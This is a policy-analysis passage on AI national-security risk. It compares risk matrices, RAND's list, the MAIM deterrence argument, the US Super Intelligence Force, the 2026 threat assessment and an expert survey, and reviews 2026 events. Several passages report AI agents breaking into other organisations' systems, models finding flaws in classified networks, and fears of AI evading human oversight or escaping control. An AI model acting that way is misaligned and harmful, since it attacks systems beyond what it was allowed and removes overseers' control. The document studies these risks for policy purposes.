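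A matrix also shows each risk as a separate point, even if one can cause another. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a cyberattack on the power industry, and the chance of a national power outage is 30% if the attack happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of an outage is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%. Even if officials plotted both risks correctly, the matrix would not show that preventing the cyberattack would cut the chance of an outage by about three-quarters.

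The British scenarios include some knock-on effects. The one for a national power outage, for instance, allows for failures of water, communications and transport. Officials revised it after voltage surges caused major outages in Spain and Portugal in 2025. The register can therefore describe a chain that starts with the outage, but it is weaker on chains that run through several entries, and weakest when one of the links is another government's reaction.

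### RAND's five problems

Strategists want to know how their own government's choices would change what other states do. Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd wrote the list of five problems that Mitre presented to the Senate. Its main use is to test policies for dealing with artificial general intelligence. A planner considers how a proposal would affect each problem in turn.

AI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate. Power could also shift more slowly and broadly if one country used AI to strengthen its whole economy and armed forces. The race to develop AI could itself cause a war, even if the feared technology never arrived, because governments act on what they believe their rivals are about to have. Other risks are that amateurs could make weapons with AI's help and that AI systems could act independently.

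A policy that reduces one of these problems can make another worse. A government that started a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence first would reduce the danger that a rival gets a wonder weapon, but the rival is likely to speed up in response, which would make the race less stable and leave both sides less time to make sure that people can control the result. A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would mean that fewer amateurs get help with weapons, but small firms would lose cheap software that might have helped the economy grow.

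Going through the list therefore gives a planner a set of trade-offs, which a matrix does not. The list does not show which trade-off is worth making, because it gives no likelihoods or costs. It also leaves out financial crashes, and it covers only systems as capable as people across most intellectual work. A model that excels only at hacking does not fit the list well, though it could help a criminal shut down a hospital.

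### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March, is an ambitious attempt to address the military, economic and criminal sides of AI together. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt used to head Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

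"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) identifies three threats to a state: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. It proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness as responses, drawing on policy for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

- Deterrence means threatening to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others with AI.
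- Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track AI chips as they track uranium, companies would guard model weights, and developers would detect and block dangerous uses, much as DNA manufacturers screen orders for known pathogens.
- Competitiveness means adopting AI in the economy and armed forces, making advanced chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan does less damage, and limiting the disruption from automation.

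Some measures would help with more than one threat. If a government knows where the advanced chips are, it can stop smugglers from selling them to terrorists and better judge which rivals could be running a very large project. RAND's list can only reveal such overlaps, while Hendrycks and colleagues recommend what to do about them. But they give no probabilities or costs, so a finance ministry could not work out how much to spend on chip factories and how much on guarding model weights.

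The strategy's security measures are also in tension with its reliance on deterrence. Guarding weights against theft makes a laboratory harder to penetrate, but deterrence works only if rivals can find out what the laboratory is doing and interfere with it. The security measures are mainly meant to keep weights from terrorists and small hostile states, so a laboratory might in principle be secure against them and still open to a superpower's spies, though any company would find that policy hard to explain to its shareholders.

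### The deterrence argument and its critics

Hendrycks and colleagues call the deterrence part of their strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument has six premises, and the fourth and sixth are mostly implicit.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless.
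2. A state that lost control of such a system while hurrying to build it would also endanger everyone else.
3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, whether they expect it to succeed or fail.
4. They can find out about the project and judge its progress in time.
5. They can sabotage it at an acceptable cost, by means that range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre.
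6. The state running the project knows this and expects its rivals to act.

If all six are true, a state gains nothing by racing openly for dominance, so each holds back. The paper claims that the AI superpowers are already in this position and calls on governments to make the standoff safer.

Those who expect AI to spread gradually through economies will doubt the first premise because, on that view, no state would gain complete dominance. Ding's history of earlier technologies supports this expectation. Even so, the second premise partly supports the argument, because rivals could still fear an accident. But a state that thought its rival was only careless might prefer to offer technical help, as the United States did when it helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Cold War.

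Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney focus on the difficulties of detection and sabotage in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a laboratory breakthrough may look like ordinary research from outside. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, because the developer can keep copies of its work and move to another data centre. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think spies could learn enough, because a few companies with weak security do most of the leading work. They also think it is realistic to set a threshold at the point where AI systems do AI research without people.

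The reply about spying is fairly convincing for projects at large companies but less so for a secret military laboratory. The threshold is harder to defend, because developers can automate research a few tasks at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this in their original paper, which lists defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems with no clean technical solution.

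Another objection is that MAIM requires a state to be willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival that has not attacked it, whereas mutual assured destruction only requires a state to promise retaliation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes limiting the danger by agreeing in advance how each side will escalate, opening data centres to some inspection and building them far from cities. Sabotage can also start with small, deniable actions.

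A state's decision to sabotage a rival's AI project could depend on small differences in estimated risk. Suppose the state thinks the project has a 5% chance of ending in domination or disaster, a loss it values at 1,000. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by 25, but it would also carry a 2% chance of starting a war that the state considers equally bad. The expected loss from war would be 20, so sabotage would be just worthwhile. If the chance of war were 3%, that expected loss would be 30 and the state would do nothing. Governments cannot estimate either chance that precisely, and the state running the project would have to guess its rival's estimates.

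The argument is therefore much stronger as an explanation of why a race could lead to an attack than as evidence that fear of an attack will prevent the race. Leaders may also give little weight to a threat that nobody has carried out, and no government has admitted to sabotaging a rival's frontier model.

### OpenAI's pathways and the America First Policy Institute's pillars

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI divide the effects of AI on relations between states into three pathways: changes in deterrence and the use of force, changes in the resources a state needs to be powerful, and changes in how well governments understand their rivals. For each pathway, they list unanswered technical questions and explain why the answers matter. For example, the amount of computing power needed to reach a critical ability affects how fast that ability will spread and whether a state that is behind has a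 reason to strike first.

This approach is useful for finding interactions between risks, because one technical fact can affect both terrorism and war. None of the national security experts interviewed felt able to predict the outcome. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described officials torn between claims that AI will end humanity and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The exercise produced a list of research questions for AI companies. This list may be more useful than falsely precise forecasts, but it will be little help to a minister who has to approve a budget this year. It also makes governments more dependent on information from companies such as OpenAI, which can choose what to tell them.

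*America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) is much readier to recommend action. Mahmood wrote it in May for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He bases his strategy on five observations: dangerous abilities will arrive at unpredictable times, America might lose its lead, defenders might not keep up with attackers, abilities spread quickly, and American laboratories are vulnerable to theft and sabotage. The strategy has four pillars for the government: understanding the technology, keeping America ahead, denying advanced AI to adversaries, and preparing for new threats such as AI-designed diseases.

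His proposal covers theft and sabotage better than RAND's list does, and it links how fast models spread to how much time defenders have. He puts the average lag of open models at three months, which matches Epoch AI's figure from October 2025, though most later measurements are longer. His proposal, too, gives no probabilities, and it doesn't say what to do when the pillars conflict. For instance, cutting regulation could help companies build faster, while protecting their models from foreign spies would slow them down.

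Mahmood's plan would also undermine the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. He wants the United States to protect its own AI from sabotage and develop tools that could disable dangerous foreign projects. He would also require adversaries to prove, through technical verification, that they are not using AI to threaten American lives. If the plan succeeded, the United States could stop China's project while China would be unable to stop America's. China's leaders would therefore have a strong reason to act before the plan succeeded.

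### A blockade of Taiwan and a freely available cyber model

Each framework misses something in a scenario where China blockades Taiwan and, in the same week but for unrelated reasons, a developer publishes an open-weight model that can break into most company networks. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would cost 5% of world output in its first year, but that estimate did not include a wave of cyberattacks.

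Suppose a British planner using a matrix starts by giving the blockade a 3% chance over two years and an impact of 5. Suppose also that, without a blockade, a major cyberattack on hospitals has a 20% chance and would cost £2 billion, for an expected loss of £400 million.

During a blockade the cyberattack would become more likely and more damaging. Officials would be distracted, hostile states might encourage criminals to strike, and hospitals would struggle to replace damaged computers while chips were scarce. If a blockade raised the chance of a cyberattack to 60% and the cost to £4 billion, the overall chance, allowing for the possibility of a blockade, would be 21.2%, which is still in the same band. The expected loss would rise by only 15%, to £460 million, and the cyberattack would stay at the same point on the chart.

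But if the blockade happens, the expected loss from cyberattacks is £2.4 billion, six times the original figure. A planner deciding how many spare computers to store needs this number, and a matrix with two separate points doesn't show it. She could add a scenario in which both events occur, but if she treated them as independent, she would put its probability at 0.6% (3% of 20%). The correct figure is 1.8% (3% of 60%), which is one band higher.

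Using RAND's list, she would ask different questions. The blockade could shift the balance of power by stopping American developers from getting new chips, and it could make the race unstable if either side feared falling behind. The cyber model fits the list less well, because the item on amateurs mainly covers weapons of mass destruction. The list is useful for finding conflicts between responses. For instance, Washington might order companies to pool their remaining chips for military models, which would strengthen its forces but could leave too few chips for the tools that defend hospitals.

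Hendrycks and colleagues cover chips, open models and sabotage, so their strategy applies to both events. However, much of its advice would come too late, because chip factories take years to build and nobody can take back published weights. Deterrence would also be harder to maintain. If a data centre in Virginia lost power during the blockade, American officials would have to decide whether the cause was sabotage of an AI project, the opening of a wider war or a criminal using a free model.

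| Interaction | Matrix | RAND's list | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks do more damage because replacement chips are scarce | Only in an extra scenario | No | Partly: they treat both dangers, but separately |
| A chip shortage slows American developers and rivals catch up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fear of falling behind leads one side to attack the other's data centres | No | Yes | Yes |
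| A government blames China for a criminal's attack and retaliates | No | Partly, as instability | Partly: they propose clear thresholds, but for sabotage of AI projects |
| The recession leaves hospitals with less money for security | Only in an extra scenario | No | No |

The strategic frameworks cover interactions between states, and the matrix can be adapted to cover some of those within a country. A planner could use RAND's list to find the links and then quantify the most important ones, as in the hospital calculation. A net assessment would go further and consider how each side would respond to the other's moves. All three are most likely to miss the last interaction in the table, because it involves a finance ministry and a health service more than any AI specialist.

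### Who does the combining

In Britain, a single ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), has overseen medium and long-term resilience since July 2024. The UK Government's update on its response to the Covid inquiry describes the arrangement. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister, chairs the committee. The Cabinet Office coordinates the work, and a lead department is responsible for each catastrophic risk. The hospital scenario would still involve several departments, since the science ministry keeps the AI risk register, the health department oversees hospitals and the Foreign Office deals with Taiwan. The committee's ministers can connect these issues only if officials tell them how they are linked.

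The United States has had no close equivalent. The U.S. Intelligence Community combines its agencies' views in an annual threat assessment, which concentrates on direct threats over the following year and leaves domestic vulnerabilities largely to other departments. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate AI policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

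Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member and says former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group has the authority to consider military, economic and technological risks together.

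Some members have other interests in the outcome. Clayton supervises the agencies that estimate foreign threats and now also helps make policy based on those estimates. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the leading AI companies while its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps write their future rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has publicly criticised Anthropic's terms and is building the system companies will use to report incidents to the government.

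The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If its 120 days run from that date, they end on 12 February 2027. The force must report to Trump on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter reportedly also raises the possibility of legally requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents.

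The force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. These topics match the usual concerns about misuse and loss of control. They do not include chip supplies, financial markets or the military balance with China, so a study limited to them would examine the cyber model in the Taiwan scenario but not the blockade. Bessent and Hegseth could cover the omitted topics, but there is no public evidence that anyone has asked them to.

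Other departments have organised their work around the force. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate investigations and prosecutions that involve AI and to serve as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December, members of the force met six companies that had signed the White House accord, CNA reported. The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they aimed to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The two sides also discussed recent discoveries in cryptography and repeated the government's view that these pose no immediate and widespread threat.

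Democrats in Congress doubt that the force will last. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. A later president could abolish the force as easily as Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. By contrast, the intelligence authorisation act for the 2021 financial year requires the intelligence agencies to produce their annual threat assessment.

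## What official assessments and practitioners say about AI

The annual threat assessment that Congress requires is the closest thing the United States has to an official public list of the dangers it faces. The 2026 edition has 34 pages, about one of which is on AI. In September the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 practitioners, most of whom had served in the US government. They worried about many things that the intelligence agencies had barely mentioned in March.

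### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

U.S. intelligence agencies based their 2026 threat assessment on information available up to 14 March and published it on 18 March, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The assessment looks about a year ahead, which is sensible for officials whose job is to warn of attacks but short for a planner deciding what to build or buy.

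The agencies project that the missile threat to the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. They offer no such long-range projection for AI, even though UK AISI's cyber tests suggest that the field moves so fast that even one year is a long time.

AI comes after drugs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic in the assessment. Gabbard (2026), then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the assessment followed a set "structure of priorities", having just cited President Trump's National Security Strategy. She probably meant the strategy's priorities. If so, the strategy partly shaped the intelligence assessment, although intelligence normally comes before strategy. The emphasis on crime was not entirely new, though. The 2025 edition had already ranked drug cartels above terrorist groups, according to The Asia Business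 Daily's *US Intelligence Agencies*.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's page on AI focuses on which country leads. The agencies write that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that China, the most capable competitor, aims to take the lead by 2030. They add that China is using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships to drive adoption at scale. If Ding's argument about how technologies spread is right, China's adoption of AI is more worrying than its laboratory research. The agencies do not say whether adoption or research matters more, or compare how widely the two countries use AI.

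Much of the remaining text covers military uses. AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars, and the agencies think it could help to design weapons, affect both attack and defence in cyberspace, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". This recommendation does not specify whether they fear a mistaken strike, a system that escapes its operators or something else, or how likely they think any of these is.

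Elsewhere in the document, the analysts use probability terms defined by the agencies' standards. "Probably" means a 55% to 80% chance, and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. For example, the analysts write that foreign hackers and ransomware groups will almost certainly continue their attacks. The AI page contains no such terms, so the hospital planner cannot get even a rough figure for her threat estimate from it.

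AI does not appear in the sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction. The agencies report that ransomware groups are moving to faster, high-volume attacks, which is consistent with criminals using AI, but they do not give a cause. They warn that advances in synthetic biology, gene editing and related fields could lead to new biological threats, but do not consider whether AI models might help someone use those advances. The only connection between AI and these subjects is in brief remarks on the AI page about weapons design and cyber operations.

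The omission looks odder given Gabbard's Senate testimony on the day the assessment was released. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), she described an operation the previous August in which attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health care bodies, emergency services and religious institutions, and said it showed what was coming. That example would have been more useful to a hospital planner than anything about AI in the written assessment.

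The classified versions may well say more. The foreword offers policymakers further information in a classified setting, and the agencies have good reason not to publish what they know about an enemy's tools. But secrecy explains the lack of detail better than the omission of the whole subject, because in the same cyber section the agencies name hostile countries, describe their aims and put North Korea's thefts and other financial crimes at $1 billion a year or more.

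Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, argue that the agencies hedge on specific cyber operations already under way and understate cyber risks. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They praise the technology section for connecting AI and quantum computing with the defence of critical infrastructure, but that section never mentions critical infrastructure.

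### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The agencies now give AI more prominence but cover fewer of its uses. Defense One reports that in 2024 the agencies raised the possibility that AI could help develop new chemical weapons, and expected governments to use generative AI to repress their critics abroad. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes without explaining their purpose, and paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones. They also described a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, a theme that continues in the 2026 edition.

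HSToday's *DIA Releases 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, listing AI, biotechnology, uncrewed systems and other developments as "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict". The 2026 assessment supports this with evidence from Ukraine, where remotely operated and autonomous weapons have led both sides to devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks.

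AI-made disinformation is the biggest omission from the U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 assessment compared with 2024. At the 2024 hearing, CIA director William Burns described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers, and Avril Haines, Gabbard's predecessor, said that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. The 2026 assessment lists disinformation among Russia's methods but does not connect it with AI.

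Defense One reports this change alongside the Trump administration's broader retreat from efforts against misinformation, which included closing a State Department office. Politics is probably the best explanation, because AI-made propaganda has spread since 2024 and a one-year horizon doesn't justify omitting a current problem. But this explanation is inferred from timing, and the agencies may cover the subject in secret.

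### British, European and Chinese assessments

Apart from its risk register, Britain publishes nothing equivalent to the American document, because the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments are secret. The most useful British comparison is a May 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027, published by the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more intense. It also expected a divide between organisations that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. The American document, published ten months later, includes neither judgement, though both matter directly to hospitals.

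The British analysts also thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Claude Mythos Preview's success on AISI's undefended test network in April 2026 suggests that the analysts expected slower progress, though it does not prove the forecast wrong. Readers could see where the judgement needed updating because the analysts gave a date, whereas the American agencies gave readers nothing comparable to check.

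In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that the agency needed to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight.

The European Union likewise keeps its main intelligence assessment secret. But Europol, the EU's police agency, published an assessment of organised crime in March 2025 with AI as a central theme. Europol described criminals using AI to write convincing messages in many languages and to impersonate people, and warned that autonomous AI could eventually lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. European leaders also still talk about disinformation. The day before the American assessment came out, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that AI had "taken cognitive warfare to the next level", Defense One reported.

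China's government publishes no annual intelligence assessment, but Chinese cyber security authorities issued an updated AI safety framework in September 2025 that lists the spread of weapons knowledge and AI escaping human control as risks. The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 goes into more detail but does not represent any government's position. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba, SaferAI and many other organisations.

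They consider misuse and crime, false or unreliable information, and failures of critical systems the most pressing risks because these are already doing considerable harm. They class loss of control as a catastrophic risk, and they think researchers do not yet understand well enough what triggers such risks. They also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

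The conference's report and the American assessment hardly overlap. The American agencies devote most of their AI page to rivalry with China and to war, while the conference's report excludes military uses. The conference treats false information as urgent, but the American agencies have stopped discussing AI's part in it.

### Who answered the survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and their median service was ten years. Respondents included retired generals, senior diplomats and former National Security Council staff.

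Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the president's executive office. Only 21%, or about 20 people, had worked in the intelligence agencies. The survey therefore mainly shows how policymakers and military officials see AI, and is weaker evidence of what the intelligence officials who wrote the threat assessment privately believe.

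The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals, without trying to recruit a representative sample. It offered $150 to those who completed a questionnaire of 30 to 50 minutes. About a third of those invited completed it, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. If half of those invited were worried, and worried people were twice as likely to respond, two-thirds of the responses would have come from worried people.

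The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The funding may have affected the choice of questions more than the answers. Several questions concern catastrophe and loss of control. The questionnaire also listed the answer options in the same order for everyone, which tends to favour options near the top.

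Respondents answered the survey while Washington was arguing over how to handle Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. But the companies disclosed that summer's most serious incidents, in which AI agents attacked real systems, only after the survey had closed, so news of them could not have affected the answers. The same people might well be more worried now.

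### Threats, benefits and loss of control

When asked to rank the main threats from AI to American security, 72% of respondents put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, while security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual handover of human decisions to machines tied at 39%. Respondents also saw large benefits, especially in cyber defence (selected by 78%) and intelligence analysis (73%).

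Respondents named the main shortfalls in America's defences as speed of response (59%), legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and business (38%). "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that the government has no independent way of testing models and depends on the companies that sell them. CAISI's small size partly supports that complaint, but the complaint overlooks the NSA's growing role.

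The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends. Because few experts answered 33%, a planner would do better to test her plans against both 15% and 75% than to treat the median as the experts' view.

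Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "outside human control", which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not define in their report, although they do define human-level AI. One person might count an agent that roamed a company's network for a weekend, while another might count only a system that nobody could ever shut down.

The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had the milder meaning in mind. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. Someone who puts the chance of lost control at 33% and the chance of such a catastrophe at 3% must think that at least ten out of eleven losses of control would not cause one.

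The institute also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. It took the idea from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. About 35% of respondents would accept only a risk below 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

IST highlights its finding that 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept. That is about 34 people, because the figure covers only the 56 who gave definite answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher band than their limit. The other nine put both in the same band, so they could include someone who expected a 2% risk and would accept 4%. In an appendix heading, IST claims that most experts place the risk above their own threshold, but only 45% of the 56 clearly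 did. Still, the finding shows that many of these officials think their country is taking a risk they would not choose to take.

Respondents' median estimate for the arrival of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The survey asked for an early, a central and a late date, but 17 people gave dates that were out of order, and the institute kept only their central estimates. Such mistakes are common when people state probabilities, but they are a reason not to treat the forecasts as precise.

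### Limits on military use

There was much more agreement about what AI should never do. The table gives support for the limits that the survey proposed.

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
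| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| AI must not escalate an operation by itself | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No use of AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The near-unanimity on nuclear weapons is reassuring, but the question was easy because American law and the 2024 understanding with China already favor the same answer. The two least popular limits, which closely resemble the two that Anthropic refused to drop in its dispute with the Pentagon, are more informative. Slim majorities supported them, so the dispute reflected a division among practitioners as well as a disagreement between a company and the government.

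On war more generally, 62% of respondents put AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns. While 54% expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, 7% expected it to make escalation less likely. The United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, according to 61%, and 10% were opposed. Only 10% would prioritize developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although the leading developers are trying to build it.

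### Cyber, nuclear and biological risks

The 42 respondents who chose to answer questions on cyber security expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. Of these, 88% foresaw significant or transformational gains for defenders, yet 57% expected the balance to tilt towards attackers. These views are compatible if attackers adopt AI first, as in the hospital example. Nine in ten rated the discovery and use of software flaws a high or critical risk. Several thought the greatest danger lay with poorly funded water, power and municipal systems rather than large companies.

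Nobody in this group, which IST describes as mostly cyber security experts, was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. About 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it would depend on how the system was built. But only 16% of all participants, or about 18 people, named cyber security as a main area of expertise, so that description probably overstates the group's expertise.

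Another 42 people answered questions about nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks of adding AI to nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, while 21% were positive. Respondents worried more about accidents than about sabotage. A mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warning was among the top three risks for 62% of them, and the same share included officers trusting the machine too much under time pressure. A few said a weaker nuclear state might build an automatic retaliation system, which could malfunction. Respondents saw checking compliance with arms control as AI's clearest benefit, and 72% supported confidence-building measures specific to AI.

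The biology and chemistry group had only 25 members. Thirteen (52%) thought AI favoured attackers, six (24%) saw a rough balance and three (12%) thought it favoured defenders. They worried more about biology than chemistry, since a pathogen can spread by itself. About 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years.

The specialists surveyed disagreed about whether designing a pathogen is the hard part. One wrote that design was "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens in a lab". The trial with novices tested some of the practical skills involved, but it was inconclusive. The survey shows that specialists are worried, but it does not measure how much a model helps. Some of them may have seen classified evidence, which outsiders cannot weigh. Asked which use of AI would most reduce the danger, 36%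 chose better surveillance for new pathogens, 20% chose screening DNA orders, and 20% chose faster development of medicines.

### Why the survey and the official texts differ

| Subject | Intelligence agencies, March 2026 | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI in cyberattacks | A brief mention, outside the cyber section | 90% of 42 call AI-aided discovery and use of software flaws a high or critical risk |
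| AI and biological weapons | No mention | 52% of 25 think AI favours attackers |
| AI-made disinformation | No mention | A top-three threat for 51% |
| Loss of human control | A call for humans to keep control | Median chance of 33% within ten years |
| China | The main rival for leadership | 54% expect AI to raise the risk of escalation |

Some of the gap comes from the different periods covered. If the chance of losing control were the same every year, 33% over ten years would mean about 4% in the first year, and probably less if the danger grows as models improve. The agencies would call a 4% chance remote, and a short document about the coming year has little room for remote dangers. But the difference in periods does not explain why the agencies left AI out of the cyber section, since criminals were already using it.

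The agencies also have a narrower job, which is to watch foreign states, terrorists and criminals. That job doesn't include a model escaping from an American company's test or their own government's slow response, both of which respondents were free to criticise. This difference explains much of the agencies' silence on loss of control, but much less of their silence on biological weapons, which are part of their job.

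The agencies stopped collecting information in mid-March, a few weeks before AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview. The survey began at the end of April, and many officials may have changed their minds about cyber risk by then. The agencies might have written a different cyber section in May.

The institute asked only about AI and offered a list of dangers, so its survey could not show whether respondents fear AI more than fentanyl or Russian missiles. The agencies, by contrast, had to fit every threat into 34 pages. A practitioner could therefore give a pessimistic answer to every question and still agree with the agencies about which threats should take priority.

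Political priorities probably explain some of the remaining difference. The AI page reflects the administration's desire for faster adoption, its main goal of leading China and its lack of interest in countering disinformation. The survey's sponsors had interests too, and the institute recruited people already concerned with AI. Recruiting them could have raised the survey's numbers, but it would not explain why disinformation was prominent at the 2024 hearing and absent from the AI discussion two years later.

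The next edition, the first under Jay Clayton, should help distinguish between these explanations. If the agencies discuss AI in the cyber section, the March date was probably the main reason it was absent from that section this year. If they still leave out AI-made disinformation, timing will be a much weaker explanation for that omission.

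## Gaps exposed by the events of 2026

The intelligence agencies finished their threat assessment in mid-March 2026, and over the next nine months planners could compare their methods with real events. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos models after one of them found weaknesses in the government's classified systems. From July, developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. In December, officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use.

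### The Mythos tests and the June directive

On 11 June Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Later that month an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

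Warner's claim is much stronger than the official's, because an attacker who has found a flaw may still be unable to reach it or use it to get in. Warner was repeating what he said Rudd had told him, and outsiders cannot tell how close the unnamed official was to the tests. Both accounts support the finding that the model quickly found real weaknesses in important systems, and a planner can rely only on that. It is still serious, since the government presumably guards those systems better than most hospitals guard theirs.

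Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos that was already on general release. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and said it did not think the government's security concern justified the steps taken. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, then asked the administration to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many in the group regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

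The government later lifted the limits. By 1 September Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, as 9to5Mac reported.

Both sides could cite the classified tests. A model that finds flaws in government networks is valuable to the people who fix them, and dangerous for the same reason if a hostile service obtains it. Officials had no published method for weighing this benefit against the risk.

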